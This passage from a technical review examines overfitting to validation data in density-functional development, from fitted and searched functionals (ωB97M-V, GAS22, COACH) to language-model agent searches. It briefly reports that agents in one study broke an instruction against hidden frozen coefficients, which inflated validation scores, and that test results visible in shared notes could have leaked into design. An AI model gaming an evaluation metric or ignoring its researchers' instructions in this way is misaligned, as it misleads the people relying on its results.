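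So many fits are feasible because the energy is linear in the coefficients as long as the electron density stays fixed. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon computed each molecule's density once, with uncorrected functionals, and recorded how much each term would contribute to each data point. If A is the table of contributions, y the list of errors to correct and W the weights, the best coefficients are

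b = (AᵀWA)⁻¹AᵀWy

One 64-core machine can do about two billion of these fits a day. The shortcut is approximate, because in a real calculation the density adjusts to the functional. For the one functional that had been fully optimized, this adjustment changed the errors by about 0.05 kcal/mol on average.

Only 1,108 data points, those with the most trustworthy reference values, determined the coefficients. Another 1,193 points had zero weight in the fit. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon call these the test set, but it was a validation set, because they state that they used it to guide how many coefficients to include, and which.

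They discarded fits that placed pairs of rare-gas atoms more than 0.1 ångström too close together or too far apart, then ranked the rest by total error, which pools both sets. They found the lowest total error for each number of coefficients. Starting from the simplest fit, they accepted another coefficient only if it lowered the total by more than 0.05 kcal/mol.

The best class combined VV10, a dispersion term computed from the density, with range-separated exchange, in which the share of exact exchange grows with the distance between electrons. These are its weighted errors in kcal/mol for four conventional cut-offs and for the fit that the rule selected:

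| Powers of u included | Coefficients | Training set | Validation set | Rare-gas curves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 7 | 3.59 | 2.72 | 1.87 | 3.13 |
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 3.34 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 2.78 |
| 0 to 3 | 13 | 3.30 | 2.37 | 1.28 | 2.82 |
| 0 to 4 | 16 | 3.14 | 2.36 | 14.00 | 4.22 |
| Selected subset | 7 | 3.36 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 2.68 |

Training error falls at every step from 7 to 16 coefficients, while total error falls and then rises. Plotted against the number of coefficients, the lowest total errors in each class trace a rough parabola. (Validation errors are lower than training errors only because the validation set consists mostly of weak interactions, where the energies are small.)

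The rise on the right-hand side of the parabola is less well supported than it looks in the plots. Validation error is only slightly higher at 16 coefficients than at 10. Nearly all of the jump in total error comes from the rare-gas curves, 123 validation points that count towards the total but not towards the validation column. These points have a weight of 2,500, so the 14.00 in the table corresponds to an actual error of 0.28 kcal/mol. That is still large, because the energies on those curves are typically 0.05 to 0.14 kcal/mol. Without those 123 points, the total error would be 2.78 for the 16-coefficient fit and 2.75 for the selected fit. A 13-coefficient fit constrained to be exact for the uniform gas had training and validation errors of 3.34 and 1.94, almost the same as the selected fit's, but it also failed on the rare gases.

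The study had no third data set on which to test the selected fit, so its figure of 1.92 still includes any luck that helped that fit. The lowest validation error among the 81,919 fits in this class was 1.53, which developers could have reported if they had ranked the fits by validation error alone. Pooling the two sets and adding a penalty of 0.05 per coefficient meant forgoing much of this apparent improvement.

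Luck affected which fit won, but this probably did little harm. The two best seven-coefficient fits differ by a single power in one series, and their errors are nearly the same on all ten of the study's measures. Other selection rules led to the same winner or a very similar one, and the winners of all nine classes had seven to nine coefficients.

Mardirossian and Head-Gordon also refitted the winning form to all 2,301 points. The coefficients barely changed; the largest change was from 1.18 to 1.29. This shows that the training set was large enough to determine the coefficients. It does not test the choice of form, because the added points had already been used to help choose it.

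### From ωB97X-V to ωB97M-V

The selected form became ωB97X-V, which has seven linear coefficients and three other constants for range separation and dispersion. The next two functionals came from a much larger space because they add the electrons' kinetic energy as a second variable. With powers up to eight in that variable and four in u, there are 135 terms and roughly 10⁴⁰ possible forms.

No computer can fit them all. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon (2015), in *Mapping the genome of meta-generalized gradient approximation density functionals*, searched in steps:

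1. They cut the menu to 72 terms and fitted all 1.47 billion combinations of seven.
2. They kept the 100,000 fits with the lowest total error on 1,095 training and 1,153 validation points.
3. They removed fits with unphysical exchange, very large coefficients or too much sensitivity to the numerical grid.
4. They found the term that occurred most often among the survivors, made it compulsory, and fitted all combinations of seven more.

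The researchers repeated steps 2 to 4 until the total error stopped falling, at 15 coefficients. They then fully optimized that fit and found that the shortcut's error estimates were off by more than 0.2 kcal/mol on average, four times the 2014 threshold for accepting a coefficient. So they recomputed the densities with the nine compulsory terms in place and ranked the fits again. This time they chose a form with 12 coefficients and no exact exchange, which became B97M-V.

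The 2016 search for ωB97M-V followed the same plan with exact exchange included, and it covered about 10 billion fits. The search was adaptive because validation errors helped to decide which terms became compulsory. One filter also required accurate bond lengths on 95 energy curves taken from the training and validation sets. The lowest total errors for 10 to 15 coefficients were 5.04, 3.52, 3.46, 3.44, 3.42 and 3.39. Under the 0.05 rule, the twelfth coefficient was accepted because it lowered the error by 0.06, and the thirteenth was rejected because it lowered the error by only 0.02. The error kept falling slowly after the eleventh coefficient and never rose, so the rule set the number of coefficients, and a threshold of 0.07 would have given 11.

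### What the third sets showed

Both functionals had a third dataset for testing the final version. B97M-V's had 212 points. Its error on weak interactions was 0.20 kcal/mol on the validation set and 0.38 kcal/mol on the third set. The third set contains much larger energies, and 12 of the 14 other functionals that Mardirossian and Head-Gordon tested had errors that grew by a larger factor, so the increase is not good evidence of overfitting.

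Its results for thermochemistry are less reassuring. On the validation set, B97M-V had an error of 3.84, 45% below the 6.94 of B97-D, an older functional that also lacks exact exchange. On the third set, the errors were 3.77 and 4.06, 7% lower for B97M-V. Part of the validation lead came from one family of 19 energies for separating simple alkanes into atoms, where B97M-V's error was 1.36 and B97-D's was 10.48. The third set was also not entirely new, since 35 of its points had been validation data for ωB97X-V.

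The third set for ωB97M-V, the 1,152 test points of MGCDB84, is larger and cleaner. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon found that ωB97M-V had the lowest error of 11 functionals on many parts of this set, including 207 pairs of molecules (0.16 kcal/mol, against 0.20 for ωB97X-V) and 69 groups of three molecules (0.32 against 0.39). On the largest part, 519 amino-acid energies, it came third at 0.32, behind B97M-V at 0.28 and ωB97X-V at 0.30.

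Their summary figures pool this set with the validation set, but they also list errors for individual data sets, so the errors for the two can be calculated separately. The table compares ωB97M-V with ωB97X-D, whose developers finished it in 2008 and so could not have chosen it using this validation set. Errors are in kcal/mol, and the last digit of some test errors is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

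| Kind of data (validation / test points) | ωB97M-V, validation | ωB97M-V, test | ωB97X-D, validation | ωB97X-D, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding of pairs, easy (1,106 / 327) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Binding of clusters (120 / 103) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Isomerization, easy (89 / 590) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Isomerization, difficult (80 / 8) | 1.1 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
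| Thermochemistry, easy (600 / 60) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Thermochemistry, difficult (234 / 24) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| Barrier heights (96 / 40) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

ωB97M-V is more accurate than ωB97X-D on six of the seven kinds of test data, usually by a wide margin. Luck in the selection cannot explain a lead that persists on data nobody had yet compiled.

ωB97M-V's lead over ωB97X-D shrank in some categories. On easy isomerization energies, its error was 17% of ωB97X-D's in validation and about 45% in the test. The lead also shrank on both kinds of binding energy, and on barrier heights ωB97M-V fell behind. Its relative position improved on both kinds of thermochemistry and on difficult isomerization. Of the kinds of data in the table, the developers had weighted binding and easy isomerization most heavily. With M06-2X as the baseline, the lead shrinks in the two binding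 categories and easy isomerization, and grows in the other four categories.

Selection would produce this pattern, since it favours fits that happen to do well where the weights are largest. Distribution shift could also produce it, because the easy isomerization energies in the validation set come from small molecules and sulfate–water clusters, while most of those in the test set come from amino acids.

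### How much luck ten billion fits can supply

The expected optimism from choosing among k candidates is at most σ√(2 ln k), which is 5.1σ for the 491,508 candidates of 2014 and 6.8σ for the 10 billion of 2016. Because the 2016 search was adaptive, it is safer to count all of the roughly 10⁴¹ forms it could have ended with, which raises the limit to only 13.7σ.

Correlation between the candidates' scores lowers these figures, and the scores here are probably correlated because the rival fits share eight compulsory terms. At a correlation of 0.99, the ceiling for 10 billion candidates is 0.7σ, and at 0.9 it is 2.1σ. The correlation among top-ranked fits therefore matters more than whether there were a million candidates or 10 billion, and the developers could have measured it from the fits they had saved.

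The chance error in a single score, σ, is harder to estimate. Of the 2,965 validation points, 1,349 are energies of just 97 pairs of molecules or atoms at various distances, and the ten rare-gas pairs among those 97 carry by far the largest weights. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 2,965, and σ is probably larger than that number would suggest.

The 0.05 rule offers some protection, like the margin in Blum and Hardt's Ladder, but it applies only to comparisons between fits with different numbers of coefficients. Among the billions of fits with the same number that pass the filters, the procedure picks the one with the lowest total error, however small the difference.

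### Do more parameters make a functional less transferable?

Chemists usually distrust functionals with many parameters. In their paper on ωB97X-V, Mardirossian and Head-Gordon give the usual view that more parameters guarantee a better fit to the training set, but a functional with fewer is more likely to be transferable. By this standard, ωB97M-V, with 12 coefficients, compares well with M06-2X, which has 29, and M08-HX, which has 47.

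However, Mardirossian and Head-Gordon acknowledge in their 2015 paper that there is no unique way to count parameters, and they give two figures for each functional. B97M-V has 12 fitted parameters, or 17 including the constants its developers took from earlier functionals. Neither figure accounts for the choice of terms. There are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick 12 terms from 135, and the developers used validation data to help choose among them.

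In *Fitting Elephants in the Density Functionals Zoo*, Peverati (2021) argues that the number of parameters is useless as a measure of transferability. The central demonstration is that a single parameter is enough to represent every modern functional. One could, for example, join the digits of all 47 coefficients of a functional into one long number and add a rule for separating them again. The resulting one-parameter functional would make exactly the same predictions. Peverati proposes replacing the parameter count with three statistical criteria and uses them to rank 60 functionals. One is based on cross-validation, which repeatedly refits a model with part of the data left out. The other two are the Akaike and Vapnik–Chervonenkis criteria, which in their usual forms add a penalty for a model's complexity to its error on the data.

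The demonstration shows that parameter count is not a valid way to compare functionals of different designs. The count is more meaningful within one family of least-squares fits, where every coefficient is an ordinary number multiplying a fixed term and each added coefficient gives the fit more freedom. Even there, the 2014 results show that the count is a weak guide, because the choice of terms mattered at least as much as their number. Three of the fits discussed above, including the conventional fit up to u² that is exact for the uniform gas, have seven coefficients, and their validation errors are 2.72, 2.25 and 1.92.

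COACH provides a more direct test, because it belongs to the same class of functional as ωB97M-V but has 73 linear coefficients instead of 12. Liang and Head-Gordon (2026) started with 289 candidate terms. For each permitted number of terms from 24 to 80, they used an optimizer to look for the subset with the lowest training error, subject to limits that kept the functional physically reasonable and insensitive to the numerical grid. They repeated these fits for many combinations of design options, such as the starting correlation formula, and compared the results by mean NER on GSCDB137. They put the nominal number of possible subsets at 10⁷⁶ times the number for ωB97M-V.

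The physical limits remove some of the freedom that the extra coefficients add. COACH fully satisfies seven of the 17 known exact conditions on the functional, while ωB97M-V satisfies four.

On GSCDB137, COACH has a mean NER of 0.934, against 1.067 for ωB97M-V with an added dispersion correction. Of the five functionals compared, only COACH has a mean below 1. But Liang and Head-Gordon used every data set in that average either to fit COACH or to choose its design. They warn that such results cannot by themselves "establish out-of-sample transferability", and this applies to the whole 13% improvement. The vibrational frequencies give another reason for caution. They were not used in the final fit of the coefficients, and they are one of two categories where COACH does worse than ωB97M-V, at 1.05 against 0.92.

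Liang and Head-Gordon therefore tested the finished functional on nine further data sets, one of which they split into two parts. COACH had the lower error in seven of these ten comparisons. It did much better on 3,366 atomization energies (1.25 kcal/mol, against 1.84 for M06-2X) and on 1,308 isomerization energies of hydrocarbons (1.00 against 1.38 for ωB97M-D4). It did worse on hydrogen-bonded clusters, on reaction energies of molecules in triplet states, and on the barriers of 1,881 substitution reactions. One of the tests in which it had the lower error, on 27 large complexes, is not fully independent of the development data, which included 11 of the complexes with less accurate reference values.

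Only two of the ten comparisons used the same code and settings for both functionals. For the other eight, Liang and Head-Gordon took the best hybrid result from the study that introduced the data. Differences in computational settings could favor either functional in those eight. They are also biased against COACH, because each competing functional was picked as the best of several on the same data set, so its score partly reflects luck.

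In four of the comparisons the rival was ωB97M-V itself, which allows a rough check on the improvement seen in development:

| Kind of data | COACH's error relative to ωB97M-V, development data | Later test set | Relative error there | Same code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition metals | 18% lower | Ionization energies and electron affinities (92) | 3% lower | Yes |
| Weak interactions | 4% lower | Atmospheric clusters (218) | 6% lower | Yes |
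| Thermochemistry | 18% lower | Atomization energies across the periodic table (2,097) | about 8% lower | No |
| Barrier heights | 19% lower | Substitution reactions (1,881) | 7% higher | No |

The development figures are ratios of NERs and the later ones are ratios of mean absolute errors, so they are not strictly comparable. Each later set also covers a narrower range of chemistry than its category in GSCDB137. Even so, three of the four improvements are much smaller on the later data or have reversed, as one would expect if part of the 13% came from fitting and choosing the functional on the same data used to calculate it. On the transition-metal set, which functional is more accurate depends on the error measure, since COACH's root-mean-square error is slightly higher than ωB97M-V's (11.23 against 10.90).

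COACH has 73 coefficients, six times as many as ωB97M-V, yet it does about as well on these four later sets, or slightly better. If that many coefficients had caused serious overfitting, COACH should have done clearly worse, so these results give little support to the common suspicion of large parameter counts.

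## Automated searches that choose functionals by validation error

Mardirossian and Head-Gordon drew every candidate from a menu of terms that they had written down in advance. Newer searches write their own formulas by repeating a loop:

1. Propose a formula, usually by changing an earlier one.
2. Fit its coefficients to the training data.
3. Score the fitted formula on the validation data.
4. Use the scores so far to decide which formulas to change next.

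Step 4 makes the selection adaptive. A formula that scored well by luck can become the parent of many others, which inherit the features that happened to suit the validation data. The search does not use the test data.

Three groups have run such searches on MGCDB84, starting from ωB97M-V or its close relatives. All three saved time by using fixed electron densities from ωB97M-V. Researchers later recalculated only two of the functionals, GAS22 and O159, letting the densities adjust, and the errors hardly changed.

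### Random changes and GAS22

Ma and colleagues' 2022 program, SyFES (Symbolic Functional Evolutionary Search), stores a functional as a list of instructions, such as "multiply these two quantities" or "take the cube root". ωB97M-V takes 28 instructions. The program maintains a population of up to 100 functionals. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the one with the lowest validation error and randomly changes one instruction in the copy. It then fits the new functional from five random starting points, keeps the fit with the lowest training error and adds it to the population. When the population exceeds 100, the program removes the oldest member regardless of its score, so a functional that scored well by luck can't stay forever, although its descendants can.

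Ma and colleagues first tried SyFES on a problem with a known answer, using reference energies they had computed from the exchange part of B97. Starting from an empty formula, the program found an equivalent of B97 exchange in fewer than 4,000 changes, with errors below 0.001 kcal/mol on both validation and test data. There was nothing to overfit, because the reference values contained no noise and one candidate could match them exactly, neither of which is true of real molecules.

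In the main experiment, 12 separate evolutionary searches starting from ωB97M-V tried 29,628 formulas, and the one with the lowest validation error became GAS22. Its exchange part has the same form as ωB97M-V's, but its opposite-spin correlation contains a cube root that ωB97M-V's power series cannot express. A control search that picked parents at random made little progress. The gains therefore came from the validation feedback, which also created the opportunity to overfit.

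The following table gives the WRMSDs in kcal/mol. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani recalculated the figures for the two published functionals. The middle row is the functional from which the evolutions started. Ma and colleagues made it by refitting all the constants in the semilocal part of ωB97M-V, including three that its developers had taken from earlier work.

| Functional | Training | Validation | Test |
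|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V, as published | 3.32 | 3.53 | 4.31 |
| ωB97M-V's form, refitted | 2.97 | 3.82 | 4.47 |
| GAS22 | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.60 |

The refit's coefficients overfit the training data, since training error fell while validation and test errors rose. GAS22 fits the training data less closely than the refit but has lower errors on the validation and test sets, so selection by validation error corrected the problem. GAS22's lead over the published ωB97M-V is 2% on the validation set and 16% on the test set. If its validation score had been mostly luck, its lead would have been larger on the validation set than on the test set.

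### Language-model agents and the frozen coefficients

In May 2026, Duston and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, published a search in which language models propose the changes. One step plans a change, another turns the plan into code, and a third records what happened and why. The program maintains four populations, or islands, and occasionally copies good functionals between them. It draws 80% of parents at random from everything found so far and 20% from the best functionals. The score is

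score = (3.45 / validation error) × 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of physical and numerical checks that the formula fails.

The researchers ran the search with two models. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 produced the SAFS26 functionals, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the AFS26 functionals. The suffix "a" means the search enforced three physical checks, and "b" means it also enforced a numerical check. The last row comes from a separate experiment with a single population.

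| Functional | Validation | Test | Validation and test pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 4.02 | 3.64 | 4.07 |
| GAS22 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 3.77 |
| SAFS26-a | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| SAFS26-b | 3.78 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| AFS26-a | 3.74 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| AFS26-b | 3.65 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Single population | 3.64 | 4.09 | not given |

SAFS26-a and AFS26-b have the same validation error, but SAFS26-a's test error is 6% lower than ωB97M-V's, while AFS26-b's is 9% higher.

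The study's main result is that SAFS26-a improves on ωB97M-V by about 9%. That figure comes from the pooled column, which is mostly validation data and leaves out the rare-gas curves. On the test data alone, the improvement is 6%, and GAS22 has the lowest error in the table, 12% below ωB97M-V's. The pooled and test results differ more for AFS26-b, whose error is 4% lower than ωB97M-V's on the pooled data but 9% higher on the test data.

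SAFS26-a has 50 fitted coefficients and SAFS26-b has 19, yet their test errors are almost equal. SAFS26-a appeared in round 197, when the planner combined an exchange formula from one line of descent with a correlation formula from another. This was a large change, and nothing in the remaining rounds, about 200 of them, beat it. In the GPT 5.4 runs, by contrast, Duston and colleagues report that the model tended to make small changes to the current leader instead of the parent it was given. There was only one run for each combination of model and checks, so we can't conclude that GPT 5.4 itself was the cause.

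The single-population experiment tested the effect of building more directly on the best functionals. It used Seed 2.0, the model that had produced the better test results, but with one island and 80% of parents drawn from those functionals. The search reached a validation error of 3.64, the lowest of any run, but its test error was 4.09, 12% higher than ωB97M-V's. The selected formula contains 65 numbers. The agents had copied 61 of them from the parent and frozen them, so the program fitted only four.

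Freezing the parent formula's coefficients almost guarantees that a new formula will score no worse than its parent. The four new coefficients start at zero, where the two formulas are identical, and a small correction sometimes lowers the validation error slightly. Each correction is fitted to training data alone, but it becomes part of the leading formula only if the validation error falls. After many rounds, the frozen coefficients reflect many selections based on validation error. Refitting all the coefficients together would remove much of this effect, because the training data would determine them afresh. Freezing also weakens the guarantee from description length, because the description must then record the order in which the agents added the pieces.

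Duston and colleagues chose this functional because it had the widest gap of all, so the size of that gap is not typical. They provide better evidence by extending one of their ordinary searches from 400 to 800 rounds. Validation error fell slightly further, while test error rose substantially. They give no figures for these changes, but the comparison needs no baseline functional because the data stayed the same and only the amount of selection changed.

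### Eight reactions that change the baseline

The validation and test errors of ωB97M-V are 3.53 and 4.31 in the first table and 4.02 and 3.64 in the second, so the test set looks harder than the validation set in the first study and easier in the second. Duston and colleagues moved data from C20C24 into their validation set, which probably caused the difference. C20C24 is a group of eight energy differences between shapes of the carbon clusters C₂₀ and C₂₄.

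Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani checked the effect by moving all eight reactions in their own data. ωB97M-V's errors became 4.09 and 3.63, close to the ByteDance figures. Its pooled error rose from 3.87 to 4.09, against 4.07 in the ByteDance study. The move doubles each reaction's weight, although moving a reaction within a pool should not change the pooled error. The ByteDance paper doesn't list the points it moved, but they must have accounted for nearly all of the group's error.

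These eight reactions involve only two kinds of molecule and make up 0.7% of the test set but, judging by the errors before and after the move, contribute 29% of ωB97M-V's squared test error. Luck on two carbon clusters can therefore change a functional's test score by as much as the improvements these searches report.

Moving the carbon clusters from the test data to the validation data also affects how to interpret SAFS26-a's gain. 60% of the fall in squared pooled error from ωB97M-V to SAFS26-a comes from 88 difficult isomerization energies, which are 2.5% of the pooled points. The carbon clusters account for most of ωB97M-V's error in that category. Because they were now validation data, the search could select formulas with low error on them. Ma and colleagues chose GAS22 when the carbon clusters were still test data, and its squared error on them is nevertheless about 45% below ωB97M-V's.

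### O159, O396 and C356

Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, at Carnegie Mellon University, published their search in November 2026. They ran one set of agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and another on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with about 400 fits each, and used the original split of the data. They instructed the agents not to use hidden frozen coefficients, and excluded 17 formulas from the later Opus rounds for breaking this rule.

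O159, the functional they took furthest, came from Opus and has 13 coefficients. It includes a factor that weakens GAS22's same-spin correlation by 15–30% at intermediate electron densities and leaves it almost unchanged at high and low densities. O396 is a later Opus formula with ten coefficients, and C356, with 14, is the best formula from GPT-6 Astra. The last column below leaves out the eight carbon-cluster reactions.

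| Functional | Validation | Test | Test without carbon clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 3.53 | 4.31 | 3.63 |
| GAS22 | 3.46 | 3.60 | 3.17 |
| O159 | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.31 |
| O396 | 3.14 | 3.84 | 3.23 |
| C356 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.41 |

All three new functionals beat GAS22 on the validation set and lose to it on the test set, with or without the carbon clusters.

The second round of searching, from O159 to O396, lowers the validation error by another 6% but raises the test error by 0.6%. Without the eight carbon-cluster reactions, the test error falls by about 2.5%, which is still less than half the improvement in validation error.

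When the agents designed O396, they examined the errors on individual training and validation reactions as well as the scores, and added terms where the errors were large. By then, the shared notes also contained the test errors of O159 and GAS22, which the researchers told the agents not to use. Test information could have leaked into the design through these notes, though nothing in the results shows that it did.

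Luck can also enter through the fitting program. The agents fitted O145, a formula nearly identical to O159, from three different starting points:

| Fit of the same formula | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.226 | 3.333 |
| Second | 3.220 | 3.386 |
| Third | 3.237 | 3.425 |

The validation errors of these three fits differ by 0.09, while O159's lead over GAS22 is only 0.13. Within one fitting request, the program kept the attempt with the lowest training error. But the search ranked separate requests by validation error, so a repeat of an old formula could win because its coefficients happened to give a lower validation error. The second of the three fits has the lowest training error, and its validation error is 3.386. Another fit of O159's own formula had a validation error of 3.380, compared with the reported 3.332.

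As a well-matched baseline, the agents also fitted the formula without the density factor. This version has a validation error of 3.48 and a test error of 3.87. Adding the factor reduces the validation error by 4.3% but the test error by only 1.2%. Most of that gap comes from the carbon clusters, where the factor makes the functional less accurate. Without them, the reduction in test error would be about 3.4%. The factor seems to capture something real about this kind of chemistry, although gains of this size are close to the variation between repeated fits.

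C356 did worse against its matched baseline, a version of GAS22 that the same program had refitted to the training data. Its validation error is 3.6% lower than the baseline's, but its test error is 7.4% higher. Without the carbon clusters, the test error is still 6.6% higher. Most of the increase comes from weakly bound clusters and pairs of molecules. The agents' feedback had already shown that errors on pairs were getting worse, but the search ranked formulas by total error.

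Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani also reran SyFES, starting from GAS22 and stopping after 400 trained formulas. None had a lower validation error than GAS22, and the best reached 3.51. The next nine fitted the training data better than GAS22 but had validation errors of 3.55 to 3.60. The agents did improve on GAS22's validation error, but GAS22 has a lower test error than everything they found. GAS22's lower test error does not show that random changes are the better method, because the original SyFES search was about 20 times as large as the rerun.

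### How much overfitting there was depends on the baseline

Validation points have doubled weights, so the gaps between validation and test error are best compared as ratios. The table below gives the percentage difference between each functional's ratio of test error to validation error and the same ratio for a baseline. Zero means that the functional's lead over the baseline was proportionally the same on the test set as on the validation set. A positive figure is the percentage by which its test error exceeds the value that would have preserved that lead. The figures for O159, O396 and C356 leave out the carbon clusters.

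| Functional | Excess relative to ωB97M-V | Excess relative to GAS22 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFS26-a | +3% | +10% |
| SAFS26-b | +1% | +7% |
| AFS26-a | +12% | +18% |
| AFS26-b | +20% | +27% |
| Single population | +24% | +32% |
| O159 | −3% | +8% |
| O396 | 0% | +12% |
| C356 | −1% | +11% |

The two SAFS26 functionals and the three from Carnegie Mellon show almost no overfitting when ωB97M-V is the baseline, but all five show overfitting when GAS22 is. Including the carbon clusters widens the gap between the two baselines. O159's figures become −6% with ωB97M-V and +10% with GAS22, and O396's become 0% and +18%.

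Researchers used this validation set to help choose both baseline functionals, so comparing against either one can hide some of the overfitting in later functionals. But GAS22 also has the lowest test error of any functional in these studies, and the lowest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, so using it as the baseline probably overstates how much the others overfitted. For SAFS26-a and O159, the true amount of overfitting is likely between the values in the two columns. For the two AFS26 functionals and the single-population run, the excess is above 10% against either baseline, so the conclusion that they overfitted is much safer.

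ωB97X-D, which nobody chose on this set, would be a better baseline, but neither study includes it in its MGCDB84 comparison.

The number of formulas tried does not explain the pattern. SyFES tried about 74 times as many as a 400-round agent search, yet its winner held up best on the test set. In theory, going from 400 to 29,628 fixed candidates raises the upper bound on optimism only from 3.5σ to 4.5σ. The amount of feedback may matter more. SyFES used validation errors only to pick a parent from each group of 25, which it then changed at random. The agents could read the scores and build on the best formula so far, and those at Carnegie Mellon could also see errors for each category of reaction. But the programs also differed in how they fitted coefficients and which variables they could use, so these studies can't isolate the effect of feedback.

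### O159 and GAS22 on GSCDB137

Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani then tested the frozen functionals on 36 data sets from GSCDB137 whose molecules were small enough for their computers. The mean NER was 1.139 for O159, 1.144 for ωB97M-V and 1.190 for GAS22. GAS22 therefore had the highest error of the three, although it had the lowest test error on MGCDB84. O396 had a lower validation error than O159, but again it did not have a lower test error. When both used ωB97M-V's densities, the mean NER was 1.147 for O396 and 1.141 for O159.

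The difference between O159 and ωB97M-V is well within what chance could produce. For O159 and GAS22, the evidence is mixed. A test based on ranks gives a p-value of 0.02, but the 95% interval for the difference in means runs from −0.085 to 0.165. This comparison depends heavily on one set of total energies of heavy atoms, on which GAS22's NER is about 0.7 and O159's is 2.5. Without this set, GAS22 would trail O159 by 0.106 instead of 0.052.

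Luck in selection is unlikely to explain the change of rank, because both functionals had already been tested on data that played no part in choosing them. The new data cover different chemistry, and the mean NER weights every set equally, whereas eight reactions can dominate MGCDB84's test WRMSD. GAS22's better test score is therefore stronger evidence of its accuracy on MGCDB84's mix of reactions and weights than of its general accuracy.

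The density factor in O159 lowered the mean NER from 1.036 to 0.979 on the 16 sets with forerunners in MGCDB84. On the 20 new sets, it lowered the mean from 1.312 to 1.270, but without the heavy atoms it raised the mean by 0.011. So the improvement was most consistent on chemistry like that used to fit and choose the functional.

The researchers had also used the factor's effects in MGCDB84 to record predictions of whether it would improve or worsen results on each of 23 sets. They got 14 right, but predicting an improvement for every set would have got 17 right.

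### What physical constraints prevented

Both agent studies checked each formula in four ways:

- Swapping the labels of the two electron spins must not change the energy.
- Exchange must have the right strength in a uniform electron gas.
- The exchange factor must stay the same when the whole density is stretched or compressed.
- The energies of 18 atoms must hardly change when the computer uses a finer grid of points.

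Duston and colleagues also searched without penalising functionals that failed these checks. In one such run, every top-scoring functional failed at least three of the four checks, and the best, SAFS26-x, failed all four. It contains a term proportional to the difference between the two spin densities, so its energy depends on which spin is called "up". The search kept the term because it reduced errors on molecules with unpaired electrons, such as oxygen. Chemistry programs normally give the more numerous spin the same label, so a test set prepared in the usual way would not expose the mistake. SAFS26-x also estimates the density's curvature by comparing neighbouring grid points, and changing the grid moved an atom's energy by up to 0.1 kcal/mol, almost seven times the limit.

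The checks caught errors that held-out energies would have missed, but they did not prevent validation-score overfitting. SAFS26-x has a validation error of 3.95 and a test error of 3.49. Its ratio of test to validation error is 2% below ωB97M-V's, so it shows no excess by that measure. AFS26-b passed all four checks but has an excess of 20%. The difference may be partly because the unconstrained search made little progress on the validation set, so less of its improvement there was due to chance. A formula can also pass every check and have coefficients that suit a particular set of reactions.

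Even with the penalty, a formula that fails one check can win if its validation error is more than 10% lower than that of the competing formula. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani used the same penalty during their search but required a functional to pass every check before they calculated it in full.

The four checks also leave many physical conditions untested. O159 passes them all but wrongly gives a uniform electron gas no same-spin correlation. When the agents forced related formulas to give the correct value, their validation errors rose by 0.29 and 0.58 kcal/mol. GAS22 fails the uniform-gas check for exchange, with a deviation of 0.012 against a limit of 0.005, but has the lowest test error in either study.

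A search can avoid overfitting to reference energies by not using them. In *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026) revised r2SCAN this way. r2SCAN is a functional built from physical conditions without fitting to molecules. Their agents combined up to three correction terms from a list of 168, and a program rejected combinations that broke the required conditions or did worse than r2SCAN on reference systems such as rare-gas atoms. From the rest, the researchers chose the formula that responded most strongly to a variable linked to band gaps, the energies needed to free an electron in a solid.

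The result, r2SCAN+, reduced the average band-gap error on 24 solids from 1.26 to 0.96 electronvolts, as intended. On 329 reactions, its average error was 4.42 kcal/mol, compared with 4.79 for r2SCAN. No reaction energies were used to choose the functional, so selection did not bias that score. The improvement came only from 68 barrier heights and the atomization energies of 17 molecules with unusually complicated electronic structure. On the other 244 reactions, the average error rose by about 0.17 kcal/mol.

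More optimization did not improve reaction energies either. Adhikari and colleagues ran a random search under the same rules, and its best formula responded less strongly to the target variable but had a slightly lower reaction error, at 4.37. Both formulas were much worse than r2SCAN at predicting the spacing of atoms in crystals. Although r2SCAN+ had passed every physical check in the search, its average spacing error was 0.075 ångström, compared with 0.029 for r2SCAN.

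## Tests across families of chemical data, properties and error measures

A functional can suit one family of data, one property or one way of averaging errors better than another. GAS22 beat O159 on MGCDB84's test set but did worse than O159 on data from GSCDB137. Similarly, r2SCAN+ predicted band gaps better than r2SCAN but predicted the spacing of atoms in crystals much worse. Chemists can check for this by fitting a functional on one kind of data and testing it on another.

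### Fitting on A and testing on B

Gould, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and embedding transferability in data-driven representations of chemical space*, made this test systematic. They fit a functional to data set A and measure its mean absolute deviation (MAD) on data set B. They then compare that error with the lowest that the same form can reach on B, which they find by fitting it to B itself. If B@A means "tested on B after fitting on A", the transferability ratio is

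T = (MAD of B@A + η) / (MAD of B@B + η)

The offset η, set to 0.01 kcal/mol, keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when the error in the denominator is close to zero. A ratio of 1 means that coefficients fitted on A have the same error on B as coefficients fitted on B. The ratio can't fall below 1, because fitting on B already minimizes the error on B.

Gould and colleagues used double hybrids, functionals that mix in exact exchange and a correlation energy from perturbation theory. They kept the formula and the electron orbitals fixed and varied only the training data and the number of free coefficients, from one to seven. They did not select any of the resulting functionals by its score, so the ratio measures transferability, not validation-score overfitting.

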